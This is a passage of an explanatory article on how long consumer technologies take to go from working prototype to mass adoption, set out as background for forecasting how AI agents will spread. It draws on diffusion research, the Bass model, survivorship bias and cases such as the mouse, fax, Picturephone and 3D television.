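# How long consumer technology takes to go from working prototype to mass adoption, and what that implies for AI agents

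## What is being timed when people speak of a lag?

The adoption lag of a consumer technology is the time between its first appearance in working form and its use by most people. The lag is decades long for many familiar products. Inventors first sent an image by wire in 1847, and fax machines became popular in Japanese businesses only after 1960. Engineers in California built a computer mouse in 1964, and it took until 2000 for half of American households to own a computer. Scholars of marketing and technology management have measured such lags for dozens of appliances and communication devices. Working AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by acting in other software with little supervision, already exist. The record of earlier products is one of the few sources of evidence on how soon most people will use them.

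A lag has no definite length until someone fixes both ends of it, and writers fix them in different places. Four milestones cover most of the choices:

- **Working prototype**: the first device or program that people saw performing the product's main function, whether or not anyone ever sold it.
- **First product**: the first version on sale or open to general use.
- **Takeoff**: the sudden, lasting jump in sales that ends a product's slow early years.
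- **Mass adoption**: use by at least half of a country's adults or households.

The **development phase** runs from working prototype to first product, the **adaptation phase** from first product to takeoff, and the **diffusion phase** from takeoff to mass adoption. These phases are adapted from *The pattern of development and diffusion of breakthrough communication technologies* (2004) by Ortt and Schoormans, who traced the telegraph, telephone, fax, radio and television from invention to wide use. In their version, the last phase ends only when a newer technology replaces the product, which took about a century for the telegraph.

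The fax shows why the early phases need separate names. Its development phase lasted 16 years, from the first image transfer in 1847 to a commercial service between Lyon and Paris in 1863. The adaptation phase lasted about a century. Ships received weather charts by fax, newspapers exchanged pictures, and in the late 1930s publishers tried without much success to send newspapers into homes by facsimile radio. Sales took off around 1960 in Japan, where the rival telex had too few characters for written Japanese.

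Identifying takeoff requires a rule because early growth rates mislead. A product that sells 1,000 units one year and 3,000 the next has tripled its sales but is still obscure. *Will It Ever Fly?* (Golder and Tellis, 1997) therefore sets a threshold that varies with the level of sales, so that a smaller base requires a larger percentage jump. The rule identified takeoff correctly in over 90% of the product categories studied. In 16 categories introduced after the Second World War, average penetration at takeoff (the share of households that owned the product) was 1.7%. Mass adoption still required a thirtyfold increase, so a product can take off while very few households own it.

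Some published lags span more than one of these phases. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) measures incubation time from the last patent before launch to the first substantial sales. Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007) use "incubation" for the period between invention and commercialisation, so two average incubation times can cover different parts of a product's life.

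### The computer mouse, timed several ways

In *The Long Nose of Innovation* (2008), the researcher Bill Buxton dated the first mouse to around 1965. He believed that the first commercial computer to use one was the PERQ-1, a workstation that 3 Rivers released in 1980. Apple's Macintosh brought the mouse to the general public in January 1984, and Windows 95 made it ubiquitous in 1995. The lag was therefore about 15, 19 or 30 years, depending on which of these events marks its end. Buxton chose 30, the time "from first demonstration to mainstream".

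The 15-year figure no longer holds. Buxton's later timeline, *Some Milestones in Computer Input Devices* (2011), which he has kept revising, lists a mouse that the German company Telefunken sold from 1968 as the first to ship commercially. Rainer Mallebrein's team had developed it without knowledge of the American work. *From hand to computer*, a page on the history of the mouse by the German museum HNF, confirms that Telefunken offered it with a mainframe from that year. The development phase shrinks from 15 years to about four because a historian learned of a little-known machine. The date of any "first" is only the earliest that someone has found, and later research tends to push it back.

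The starting point is just as uncertain. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts*, Engelbart had the idea for the mouse at a conference in 1961 and wrote it in a notebook. His colleague Bill English built the first prototype in the autumn of 1964, and Engelbart showed it to over a thousand people in 1968. The table gives the lag in years for each pair of dates. Its last column uses August 2000, when 51% of US households had a computer, according to *Home Computers and Internet Use in the United States* (Newburger, 2001).

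| Start | Telefunken sale, 1968 | PERQ-1, 1980 | Macintosh, 1984 | Windows 95, 1995 | Computer in half of US homes, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook idea, 1961 | 7 | 19 | 23 | 34 | 39 |
| Prototype, 1964 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 31 | 36 |
| Public demonstration, 1968 | 0 | 12 | 16 | 27 | 32 |

The last two columns differ because the mouse was "ubiquitous" among computers in 1995, not among people. Only 22.8% of US households had a computer in 1993, and 36.6% in 1997. The mouse took about 36 years from its prototype to reach half of households, using computer ownership as a proxy because the surveys didn't count mice.

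The top row of the table starts from a concept, which is a description of what a product would do, such as a drawing, a notebook entry or a staged video. A prototype must actually do what the concept describes. Buxton applies this test to the trackball, a pointing device with a ball that the user rolls by hand. He credits three engineers at Ferranti Canada, who built one in 1952, over a British researcher with an earlier claim, because he found concrete evidence that the Canadians had "reduced the concept to practice" but none that the British researcher had. Counting from concepts lengthens every lag by an amount that depends mostly on how far back someone looks.

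Even among working devices, it can be hard to choose which one to count from. Philipp Reis transmitted sound electrically in 1863, Alexander Graham Bell demonstrated the telephone in 1876, and an American burglar alarm service became one of the telephone's first applications in 1877. Ortt and Schoormans give the telephone a development phase of either one year or 14, depending on whether Reis's apparatus counts.

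### Who counts as an adopter

The other end of the lag depends on what surveys count. Newburger (1999), in *Computer Use in the United States*, reported a Census Bureau survey from October 1997 that allows at least four answers to the question of how far computers had spread:

| Measure, October 1997 | Share |
|---|---|
| Households with a computer | 36.6% |
| Adults living in a household with a computer | 40.7% |
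| Adults using a computer at home | about 29% |
| Adults using a computer at home, work or school | 47.1% |

The share of adults living with a computer exceeds the share of households owning one because people who lived alone were only half as likely to have a computer as larger households. Home use is much lower, at 29% of adults, because only 70.9% of the 40.7% who lived with a computer used it. In 1984, 53.3% of adults who lived with a computer used it. Use anywhere is the highest figure because many people first used a computer at work, before they bought one.

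These differences shift the date of mass adoption. Use by adults anywhere had grown by nearly three percentage points a year since 1993, and at that pace it would have passed half in late 1998. Household ownership was 42.1% in December of that year and passed half only in 2000. The gap could be wider for other products. A household once shared a single telephone, but each person carries their own mobile phone. Counting households therefore overstates how many people have a mobile phone, because a family of four counts as having one even if only one member does.

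### The S-curve and the Bass model

The share of people who have adopted a product, plotted year by year, usually forms a stretched S. The curve starts almost flat, steepens, and levels off as the remaining buyers run out. Its standard formula comes from the marketing scholar Frank Bass, who assumed in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many others have already bought, and tested the idea on eleven durable goods.

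Take all the people who will eventually buy, and let F(t) be the share of them who have bought by time t. Among those still without the product, the rate of buying is p + qF(t). The parameter p, the coefficient of innovation, is the rate at which people buy regardless of what others do. The parameter q, the coefficient of imitation, measures how much each increase in the number of owners adds to that rate. If nobody has bought at launch, it follows that

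F(t) = [1 − e^(−(p+q)t)] / [1 + (q/p) e^(−(p+q)t)]

Kohli and colleagues fitted this curve to 32 consumer durables in the United States and got averages of p = 0.0076 and q = 0.2759. With those values, eventual buyers start out buying at a rate of 0.76% a year. Once half of them own the product, the rest buy at a rate of 0.0076 + 0.2759 × 0.5, or about 14.6% a year.

Yearly first purchases equal the buying rate multiplied by the share who have yet to buy, (p + qF)(1 − F). As F grows, the rate rises and the pool of remaining buyers shrinks. The two effects balance when F reaches (q − p)/2q, here 48.6%, and sales peak at that moment:

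t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q) = ln(36.3) / 0.2835 ≈ 12.7 years after launch

| Years after launch | 1 | 5 | 10 | 12.7 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of eventual buyers who own it | 0.9% | 7.7% | 30% | 49% | 65% | 89% |

F(t) is a share of eventual buyers, who may be far fewer than the whole population. If every household eventually buys the product, half own it after 12.9 years. If only 70% ever buy it, reaching half of all households takes 16 years, and if fewer than 50% ever do, the product never reaches mass adoption.

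Of the 32 products, the 28 whose sales had peaked took an average of 19.6 years from launch to peak, so 12.7 years is not typical of the group either. Much of the gap comes from averaging p. The electric knife and the trash compactor, two small successes that sold quickly at first, account for more than half of the sum used to calculate the mean p. The median p is about 0.0015, and using it in the formula moves the peak to nearly 19 years.

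A more basic limit is that the model starts at launch, so it leaves out the development phase and, in practice, much of the adaptation phase. Kohli and colleagues explain that researchers following Bass have taken the first year of sales to be the one in which sales reach 1% to 3% of their peak or cumulative level. Part of the reason is that trade associations often did not track a product while it sold badly. The microwave oven went on sale in 1955, but the sales series Kohli and colleagues used for it begins in 1970. Golder and Tellis observed that diffusion researchers frequently use data only from takeoff onward. A Bass curve for the fax that began in 1960 might fit very well without showing that the product had already been on sale for a century.

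The model also does not forecast well from a few years of sales. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) noted in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of people who had adopted by the last year of data, and that estimates of q tend to fall as later years are added. A forecaster who fits the curve early is therefore liable to mistake the market's current size for its final size.

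### Base rates and reference classes

When a product has little sales history, a forecaster can look at what happened to earlier products. The set of past cases is the **reference class**, and the **base rate** is how often, or how fast, something happened in those cases. The choice of class can matter as much as the choice of end points. Suppose someone wants to predict how long a new networked coffee machine with a screen will take to reach substantial sales. The machine could reasonably be classed as either housewares or consumer electronics, and Kohli and colleagues found an average incubation time of 6.1 years for housewares and 9.6 years for consumer electronics. A narrower class would resemble the machine more closely but would hold fewer cases, and each of these two had only 11 products.

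Base rates can still predict a product's adoption almost as well as its own sales record. Kohli and colleagues used four, six or eight years of sales for each of their durables to predict its penetration one to three years ahead. Forecasts from those sales alone missed by 34.3% on average, while forecasts from only the product's category and launch year missed by 37.8%. The best method combined sales, category, launch year and incubation time, and missed by 26.1%. All 32 products had succeeded, however, so these base rates describe how fast successful products spread. They leave out censored cases, the products that have yet to take off and whose lag is known only to exceed their present age.

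## How long has the wait been, and is it getting shorter?

Published averages for the wait range from six years to more than fifty. The six-year average covers only the time from first sale to takeoff for American household products in the post-war decades. The average of more than fifty years covers the time from the first idea for a product to its mass-market launch. These averages cover different phases, so they can all be right. Whether the wait is getting shorter also depends on the phase.

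### From invention to first sale

Kohli and colleagues published the most useful set of dates. They gave the years of invention and launch for each of their 32 American consumer durables and, where sales had peaked, the number of years from launch to peak. They dated each invention by the last patent before launch, which shortens the measured wait. For example, the zipper was first patented in 1893 and its modern version in 1913, so counting from the first patent would add 20 years.

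The 32 products took an average of 8.3 years to go from last patent to launch, with a median of 7. The electric knife was patented and launched in the same year, 1963, while the dishwasher took 23 years, from 1889 to 1912. Fourteen products took five years or less, and only three took more than 15. People who worked in chemicals and food products gave the researchers a similar figure of roughly ten years.

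The electronic products on the list are the closest relatives of smartphones and smart speakers:

| Product | Last patent | Launch | Years between | Years from launch to peak sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video cassette recorder | 1958 | 1975 | 17 | no peak by 1992 |
| CD player | 1969 | 1983 | 14 | no peak by 1992 |
| Personal computer | 1962 | 1975 | 13 | no peak by 1992 |
| Mobile phone | 1970 | 1983 | 13 | no peak by 1992 |
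| Radio | 1910 | 1922 | 12 | 25 |
| Black-and-white television | 1927 | 1939 | 12 | 26 |
| Digital watch | 1962 | 1971 | 9 | 12 |
| Colour television | 1949 | 1954 | 5 | 14 |
| Calculator | 1967 | 1972 | 5 | 13 |
| Cassette deck | 1961 | 1964 | 3 | 17 |
| Video game | 1972 | 1975 | 3 | 7 |

The wait was between 13 and 17 years for the video recorder, CD player, personal computer and mobile phone, and averaged seven years for the other seven products. A forecast for a new device based on the 9.6-year average for "consumer electronics" therefore combines two rather different groups.

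Kohli and colleagues define incubation time as ending when substantial sales start, but the launch dates they use are often earlier. For 26 of the 32 products, their sales data start after the launch year, by seven and a half years on average. The launch dates come mostly from histories of technology, which record when a product reached the market. So in practice their incubation time ends close to the first sale. It matches the development phase more closely than its definition implies, and most of the adaptation phase comes after it.

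The wait can also be counted from the first time anyone showed a product's main components working, which is nearly the definition of a working prototype. Ortt and Egyedi's *Do Pre-Existing Standards and Regulations Hamper or Stimulate the Development and Diffusion* uses this starting point for 50 high-tech products from the mid-nineteenth century onwards, including nylon, penicillin, the telephone and the DVD. The development phase averaged about 12.5 years. For the mobile phone it was 21 years, from a demonstration in 1962 to the market in 1983. Kohli and colleagues use the same end date but get 13 years, because they start from a 1970 patent.

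### From first sale to takeoff and peak sales

*Will It Ever Fly?*, by Golder and Tellis, examines how long new products stay obscure before they take off. According to the course notes *Take-off Disruption*, the sample covered 31 product categories: 11 that diffusion researchers usually study, 10 that were recent at the time, and 10 added during the review process. Categories from before the Second World War took an average of 18 years to go from introduction to takeoff, while the 16 post-war categories averaged six.

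Ortt and Egyedi put the adaptation phase at about 7.5 years for their 50 products, but few products come close to that average. Two of their cases date from the early 1960s:

| Product | First demonstration | First product | Large-scale diffusion | Development phase | Adaptation phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone | 1962 | 1983 | 1983 | 21 years | 0 years |
| Plasma television | 1964 | 1971 | 2001 | 7 years | 30 years |

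The mobile phone's whole wait was development time, while the plasma screen was already on sale for most of its wait. About a fifth of the products in Ortt's earlier work had no adaptation phase. Medicines are the usual example, since sales can take off as soon as a drug passes its trials.

Time to takeoff also varies by country. *Global Takeoff of New Products* (Chandrasekaran and Tellis, 2008) covers 430 combinations of 16 products and 31 countries. Products took off fastest in Japan and Norway, followed by the other Nordic countries, the United States and some other European countries. Time to takeoff also differed between products for work and products for fun. The main earlier study of Europe, by Tellis, Stremersch and Yin (2003), also measured time up to the sudden jump in sales. According to *Wider Gaps in a Flatter World?* (Sood and Van den Bulte, 2016), that study found no significant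 link between a country's income and how quickly products took off there, after controlling for other factors.

Kohli and colleagues' closest measure of mass adoption is the year of peak sales, when roughly half of the eventual buyers own the product. The 28 products whose sales had peaked did so, on average, 19.6 years after launch and 27 years after the last patent. The dishwasher took 72 years, with sales peaking in 1961.

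Products that took longer to reach the market also took longer to reach peak sales. Eight of the 28 had taken ten years or more from patent to launch, and they took another 28 years on average to reach peak sales. The 14 that had taken five years or less took another 15. Forecasters can use this pattern because they already know how long development took when a product goes on sale.

### From first idea to mass market

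Two datasets cover the whole period before a product takes off. In *Are the Pre-Diffusion Phases Shortening?*, Ortt (2010) studied 53 high-tech products first demonstrated between 1837 and 1998. The development and adaptation phases, which together run from that demonstration to the start of large-scale production and diffusion, lasted 16 years on average, with wide variation between products. In a similar set of 50 products, the two phases add up to 20 years. The four-year difference gives some idea of how much an average can change when researchers choose or date their cases differently.

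Golder, Shacham and Mitra (2009) report the longest average in *Innovations' Origins*, which traced 29 radical innovations from initial concept to mass-market commercialisation. The process took at least 50 years on average, and they split it into four stages: conceptualisation, gestation, early incubation and late incubation. Of the firms that were first to commercialise an innovation, 76% failed to launch it in the broader market. The time a product then took to take off was related to the length of its late incubation. This fits the pattern in Kohli and colleagues' data, where early delay predicts later delay.

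In 2008, Buxton coined the phrase "the long nose of innovation" for the years of work on a technology before the public has heard of it. He wrote that computing technologies typically took 20 years to go from inception to ubiquity and that 30 was not at all unusual, citing the mouse and RISC processors (a streamlined design of computer chip). From this he drew the rule of thumb that any technology that will have a significant impact in the next ten years is already at least ten years old.

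Buxton's evidence was a history of computing technologies that his colleague Butler Lampson had presented to a board of the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body. The council's *Innovation in Information Technology* (2003) gives a shorter period than Buxton did, 10 to 15 years from fundamental research to the introduction of a new category of product. Buxton used a later end point, when the technology had become a billion-dollar industry. The updated chart in the National Academies' *Universities, Industry, and Government* (2012) shows the difference, with one kind of line for the period after the first significant commercial products and another for industries with more than a billion dollars in annual revenue.

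However, the Council was not entirely consistent. It also wrote that in every case on its chart, the time from first concept to successful market was "measured in decades". For example, serious work on speech recognition began in the early 1970s, and the first successful product that let a personal computer recognise continuous speech came in 1997, about 25 years later.

The long nose is a weaker guide to consumer adoption than the other averages. The Council described its examples as illustrative rather than exhaustive, so an average over them has no clear meaning. Revenue is also a poor proxy for consumer use. Relational databases became a large industry by selling to companies, and most consumers have never knowingly used one.

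Energy technologies have taken even longer. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, found that four ways of generating electricity took a median of 43 years to go from invention to 20% of peak use, compared with 27 years for nine consumer and end-use products such as the car, the mobile phone and the LED light.

### Why the figures agree

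The table gives each dataset with its start and end points. A dash means that the source states no trend.

| Source | Sample | Start | End | Length | Trend over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli and colleagues | 32 US consumer durables | Last patent before launch | Launch | Mean 8.3 years, median 7 | None |
| Kohli and colleagues | 28 of the same products | Launch | Peak sales | Mean 19.6 years | Shorter |
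| *Will It Ever Fly?* | 31 categories of household durable | Introduction | Takeoff | 18 years pre-war, 6 post-war | Shorter |
| *Global Takeoff of New Products* | 16 products, 31 countries | Introduction | Takeoff | Varies by country and product | Shorter |
| Ortt | 53 high-tech products | First demonstration | Large-scale production and diffusion | Mean 16 years | None |
| Ortt and Egyedi | 50 high-tech products | First demonstration | Large-scale production and diffusion | Mean 12.5 + 7.5 years | – |
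| Golder and colleagues | 29 radical innovations | First concept | Mass-market launch | Mean at least 50 years | – |
| Buxton | Key computing technologies | Inception | Billion-dollar industry | Typically 20 years, often 30 | – |
| National Research Council | Key computing technologies | Initial research | New product category | 10 to 15 years | None |
| Gross and colleagues | 13 energy and consumer technologies | Invention | 20% of peak use | Median 32 years | Unclear |
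| Sood and Van den Bulte | 848 national curves for 15 durables | 1% of households | 10% and 50% of households | Yearly chance of getting there | Faster, mainly to 50% |

The microwave oven alone can produce most of the numbers in this table, depending on which dates are used. It had its last patent in 1945, went on sale in 1955 and reached peak sales in 1987. The wait was therefore 10 years from patent to launch, 32 from launch to peak sales, or 42 from patent to peak sales. Counted from 1970, when the sales series used by Kohli and colleagues begins, the wait until peak sales was 17 years. The launch date is also open to dispute. Sood and Van den Bulte point out that three earlier studies used three different American launch dates for the microwave, as much as 11 years apart.

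The averages are also consistent with one another. A development phase of 8 to 12 years and an adaptation phase of 6 to 8 add up to 14 to 20 years, and Ortt's 16 years falls within that range. Products take longer to go from launch to peak sales than from launch to takeoff because the longer interval also includes years of rapid growth. The 50 years that Golder and colleagues found include the time before anyone had built a working version, which appears to be long. If a product needs 16 to 20 years to go from first demonstration to large-scale sales, some 30 of the 50 years may lie between the idea and the demonstration. This estimate is rough because the lists of products differ.

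For most forecasts, the relevant wait starts at the working prototype, because dates for first ideas are very unreliable and the most uncertain part of the wait is over by takeoff.

### Which phases have shortened

The development phase shows no sign of shortening. Kohli and colleagues found almost no relation between the year a product launched and the time from its last patent to launch (a correlation of 0.02). The wait averaged 8.5 years for the 17 products launched before 1940 and 8.0 years for the 15 launched after 1945. In 2003 the National Research Council repeated its earlier finding that a major idea takes 10 to 15 years to go from initial research to commercial success, and noted that this still held despite shorter product cycles.

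Ortt's result is similar, and it is more convincing because the way he had to collect his cases makes recent waits look shorter than they are. A product first demonstrated in 1998 could appear in a 2010 study only if it had spread within 12 years. Ortt still found no proof that the wait had shortened over 150 years. He observed that firms may have put more resources into research and development, but that the time before diffusion had not fallen accordingly.

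The adaptation phase has shortened, at least for household products. *Will It Ever Fly?* reports a drop from 18 years to six, and Chandrasekaran and Tellis also found that time to takeoff was shortening across 31 countries. Companies already sell AI agents, so this is the most relevant part of the record for agents.

This seems to conflict with Ortt, because if the adaptation phase shortened by 12 years and the development phase stayed the same length, their total should have fallen too. The most likely explanation is the choice of products. Ortt and Egyedi studied a similar set of 50 products, of which 28 are materials or medicines, such as Kevlar and aspirin. Many such products have a short adaptation phase or none, so it can't shorten much. Dynamite, for example, was on the market within a year of its invention. A list like that could easily hide a real change among household appliances,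 so the takeoff studies are better evidence for consumer products.

The time from launch to peak sales has also shortened. In data from Kohli and colleagues, its correlation with launch year was −0.61. It averaged 23.9 years for the 17 products from before 1940 and 13.1 years for the 11 post-war products whose sales had peaked. The post-war average leaves out the video recorder, CD player, personal computer and mobile phone, whose sales were still growing when the data ended, so the true average must be higher. It is very unlikely to be as high as the pre-1940 average, because those four products would have had to peak an average of 54 years after launch.

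Products may not be spreading any faster once they have taken off. The time from introduction to takeoff fell by 12 years between the pre-war and post-war groups in *Will It Ever Fly?*, and the time from launch to peak sales fell by 11 years in the data of Kohli and colleagues. The shorter wait before takeoff could account for the whole 11-year drop. Subtracting one average from the other leaves about six years between takeoff and peak for the older products and about seven for the newer ones. The two studies used different lists of products, so the comparison is rough, but it shows little sign of faster growth after takeoff.

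Kohli and colleagues offered another account, that the imitation parameter q of the Bass model has risen over time. The correlation between q and launch year was 0.50. But Sood and Van den Bulte warn that estimates of q from short sales series are biased upward, which may have inflated some of the published evidence for acceleration. They reviewed earlier work and found that several American studies reported faster diffusion, while several others found mixed evidence or none.

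### How a start date can make adoption look faster

A chart can show adoption getting faster even when no product has spread faster, if it counts older products from their invention and newer ones from their launch. Such a chart would date television from a 1927 patent and the mobile phone from the opening of a commercial network in 1983. The mobile phone would look quick partly because the chart left out the 13 years between its patent and its launch, or 21 years if counted from its demonstration.

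The table shows the size of the effect, using dates from Kohli and colleagues for the 28 products whose sales had peaked. Only the starting point changes.

| Years to peak sales, counted from | 17 products launched before 1940 | 11 products launched after 1945 | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last patent before launch | 32.4 | 18.8 | 13.6 years |
| Launch | 23.9 | 13.1 | 10.8 years |
| First year of sales figures | 15.2 | 9.1 | 6.1 years |
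| Patent for the older group, launch for the newer | 32.4 | 13.1 | 19.3 years |

The wait shortens by nearly twice as much when the start dates are mixed as when every product is counted from its launch. Counting from the last patent also makes the newer group look slightly faster than it was, because the four electronic products that had not yet peaked were among the slowest to reach the market.

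Starting from the first year of sales figures has the opposite effect here. For the older products, those figures begin nearly nine years after launch on average, so they miss much of the slow early growth. That makes the older products look quicker than they were and hides some of the real change. Sood and Van den Bulte criticise this shortcut in several international studies because it overstates how fast products spread. The error is probably worse in poorer countries, where data collection tends to start later, so it also distorts comparisons between countries.

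How a chart defines the product can matter just as much. Adoption of speech recognition looks fast if you count from the successful software of 1997 and slow if you count from the research of the early 1970s. Charts often give a new brand or version its own start date but date an old technology from its first crude demonstration.

The choice of end point also makes recent products seem to have spread faster than they will once their use has peaked. Gross and colleagues counted a technology as widespread when its use reached 20% of its peak. That peak is known for a product people have since abandoned, such as the cathode-ray television, but for one that is still growing, it is only the highest level so far. If use later doubles, the date recorded for 20% of the peak will turn out to be the date for 10%. The newer technologies in the sample did appear to have spread more quickly, but Gross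 and colleagues wanted a larger sample, distributed more evenly over time, before calling it a trend.

### What household ownership curves add

Ownership surveys avoid some of these problems because researchers can start and stop every curve at the same level of use. In the United States, household computer ownership passed 50% in 2000, 25 years after the launch date that Kohli and colleagues give for the personal computer and 38 years after its last patent. Counting from the year when 1% of households owned a computer would avoid having to decide which machine or patent came first.

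Sood and Van den Bulte applied this method to annual figures for 15 consumer durables, including the microwave oven and the mobile phone, in 86 countries (38 rich and 48 middle-income) between 1977 and 2010. They started each of their 848 curves in the year when a product reached 1% of a country's households and timed how long it took to reach 10% and 50%. Average penetration at takeoff was 1.7% in the American data, so curves that start at 1% begin close to takeoff and leave out nearly all of the adaptation phase.

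They calculated a yearly rate instead of averaging the times. If 100 curves are still below 10% at the start of a year and eight of them pass 10% during it, the rate for that year is 8%. Curves that never reach 10% still count among those that could have. An average would have included only the curves that reached 10% or 50% by 2010. Curves that began late in the period could have done that only if they were fast, so the average would have left out the slow ones.

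The yearly rates of reaching 10% and 50% both rose over the period, and Sood and Van den Bulte concluded that diffusion had accelerated, mainly on the way to 50%. The evidence for acceleration on the way to 10% is thin, because that acceleration disappeared when they allowed for the age of each adoption curve. Their data start in 1977 and include only products that had not yet reached 1%, so all the curves were new in the first few years. Later years include many older curves, and S-shaped curves tend to speed up after a slow start. The yearly rate can therefore rise even if every product follows the same path.

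No statistical method can completely separate the effects of a curve's age, its starting year and the current year, because any two of them determine the third. A simpler check is to group the curves by the year they reached 1%. Later curves did not clearly reach 10% faster, and the evidence that they reached 50% faster was weak. An earlier study of four products in 31 countries, which did not depend on the first year of available data, also found no uniform acceleration.

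For the diffusion phase, the safest reading is that the climb from 1% to 10% of households has not clearly become faster, but the climb to half of households may have. The large, well-supported change is in the earlier phase, between first sale and takeoff.

Later adoption also depends heavily on where people live. Products reached both 10% and 50% of households faster in rich countries than in poorer ones. Over the three decades, the gap in speed to 50% widened, while the gap in speed to 10% showed no consistent trend. In India, no product in the data went from 1% to 50% of households. Rising incomes were associated with faster growth for electronics and telecommunications products, but not for home appliances. An adoption date from the United States or Japan is therefore a poor guide to the rest of the world, particularly for a product's later and less wealthy buyers.

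How soon a technology starts to spread in a country follows a different pattern from how fast it spreads afterwards. Sood and Van den Bulte cite two economic studies of production technologies, which businesses use rather than households. Comin and Hobijn (2010) followed 15 technologies in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003 and found that newer ones began to spread sooner after their invention. This trend was about as strong before 1950 as after, so computers and the internet alone cannot explain it. Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013) studied 25 technologies in 132 countries and found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon a technology arrived, but falling further behind in how intensively people used it.

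Many of the 848 curves may never reach half of households. Sood and Van den Bulte fitted a Bass model to each curve to estimate its ceiling, the share of households that would eventually own the product. A ceiling of at least half was plausible for only 381 curves, or 45%. The real share of curves is probably higher, since short series tend to understate the ceiling, but a product that has passed 1% of households is still far from certain to reach most of them.

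## What do lists of successful products leave out?

The waiting times above come almost entirely from products that people eventually bought in large numbers, which leads to two selection errors. **Survivorship bias** occurs when a sample includes only successes, so products that never caught on don't affect the average. **Hindsight bias** occurs here when researchers choose the "first" version of a product by looking back from the version that succeeded.

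Kohli and colleagues included only successful products for three reasons. Data on failures are hard to get, other diffusion studies use the same products, and managers assume that their own product will succeed ("why else would they launch it?"). These reasons are sensible if the aim is to learn how successful products spread. But the average wait of 8.3 years from patent to launch is a poor forecast for a product that hasn't launched yet, because some products never do. The bar for success was also low, since the list includes the trash compactor and the electric knife, whose sales peaked within three years of launch.

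Survivorship bias can be large. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) measured it for the market share of pioneers, the firms that were first to sell a new kind of product. Earlier researchers had put that share at about 30%, using databases that covered only surviving firms. Golder and Tellis searched old articles and books instead, and found that 17 of 36 pioneers had stopped selling. The average share was 19% among the survivors and 10% when the failures were counted as zero.

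### Three products that worked

AT&T, which then ran most of the American telephone system, began selling its Picturephone service in Pittsburgh in 1970. Callers saw each other in black and white on a screen about five inches square. According to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, the company predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and three million by the mid-1980s. A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 sets. By July 1974 it had five, and AT&T had only hundreds of subscribers nationwide (BizTech, 2017). AT&T had spent half a billion dollars on development. In *Anatomy of a failure*, Noll called the technology "an impressive success" but the service a market failure.

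Dedicated videophones never became common. Video calling spread in the 2000s as a feature of computers and smartphones that people already owned for other reasons.

The Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled scooter, went on sale in December 2001. *Understanding Unsuccessful Innovation* (Benskin et al., 2021) reports a projection of 10,000 sales a week. Six years later, total sales were 30,000, less than 1% of the roughly three million implied by that projection. A Segway cost about $5,000, and some countries banned it as too fast for pavements and too slow for roads. Police departments, tour companies and warehouses bought some. A cheaper and simpler version, the hoverboard, followed in 2013. Unlicensed copies became widespread, and most large retailers stopped selling hoverboards after reports of fires and severe injuries.

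3D television is a harder case because it sold very well at first. Shipments rose from 2.25 million sets in 2010 to over 41 million in 2012, according to Digital Journal's *3D TV is finally officially dead*. Digital TV News' *3D TV Forecast to Reach 3.2 Million Global Shipments in 2010* reported that the research firm DisplaySearch had forecast over 91 million for 2014. By 2014 manufacturers were abandoning the product, and the last two major brands, LG and Sony, dropped it in 2017.

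Shipments also overstated how many people wanted 3D, because competition was making it a standard feature and many buyers got it with a new television. LG's Tim Alessi told CNET, in *Shambling corpse of 3D TV finally falls down dead*, that "actual usage was not high".

Some in the industry had expected 3D to grow as high-definition television had. One of them told MPR News' *Who's watching?* (2012), "We've been down this road before." They based that forecast on a single earlier technology, which had succeeded.

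Falling sales alone would not have shown at the time that 3D television had failed. *Getting a Grip on the Saddle*, by Chandrasekaran and Tellis, studied ten products in 19 countries and found that a long drop in sales after takeoff is normal. It occurred in 148 of 156 combinations of product and country, and in 120 of those 148 (81%), sales later passed their old peak. An analyst who saw 3D television decline in 2013 could have used this pattern to predict a recovery. But the study began its count at takeoff, partly to leave out products that "simply failed", so its recovery rate suffers from survivorship bias too.

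### Choosing the first version in hindsight

Lists of successful products leave out technologies that never spread. The Picturephone was a failed product in 1974, but by 2020 later forms of video calling had succeeded. *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist* (Young, 2020) described a Carnegie Mellon project to recreate the "first commercial video call". Counted from 1970, video calling took 30 years or more to spread. If it had never spread, tables of adoption lags would not include those years.

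Most lists of adoption lags have this problem because researchers start with a familiar product and look back for anything that resembles it. Golder and Tellis concede that the boundaries of a product category may become clear only after the category has developed.

People also tend to misremember successful companies as pioneers. MITS was selling a personal computer before Apple, though many people think of Apple as the pioneer. About 30 manufacturers were already in the copier market when Xerox entered it in 1959, and Miller Lite arrived 14 years after the first light beer. In one database used in the earlier research, 52% of firms classed themselves as pioneers.

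The firms that led their markets during early growth had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Dating a product from the brand people remember can therefore make its lag look more than a decade too short. Golder and Tellis add that any earlier seller they missed had probably failed, since a survivor would have advertised that it was first. Missing such a seller also makes the measured lag too short, because the start date is too late.

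Golder and Tellis looked for the first working model and the first sale. For six products, their dates can be compared with those of Kohli and colleagues.

| Product | Golder and Tellis: working model, first sale | Wait in years | Kohli and colleagues: last patent, launch | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 1900, 1900 | 0 | 1889, 1912 | 23 |
| Clothes dryer | 1925, 1925 | 0 | 1930, 1939 | 9 |
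| Colour television | 1929, 1954 | 25 | 1949, 1954 | 5 |
| Microwave oven | 1946, 1966 | 20 | 1945, 1955 | 10 |
| Video recorder | 1956, 1963 | 7 | 1958, 1975 | 17 |
| Personal computer | 1975, 1975 | 0 | 1962, 1975 | 13 |

The two waits differ by at least nine years for every product. Different definitions explain only part of the gap. Golder and Tellis found a clothes dryer on sale five years before the patent given as its invention date in the other list. They also date the fax machine to a Xerox model of 1964, a century after the commercial fax service between Lyon and Paris.

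### Counting products that are still waiting

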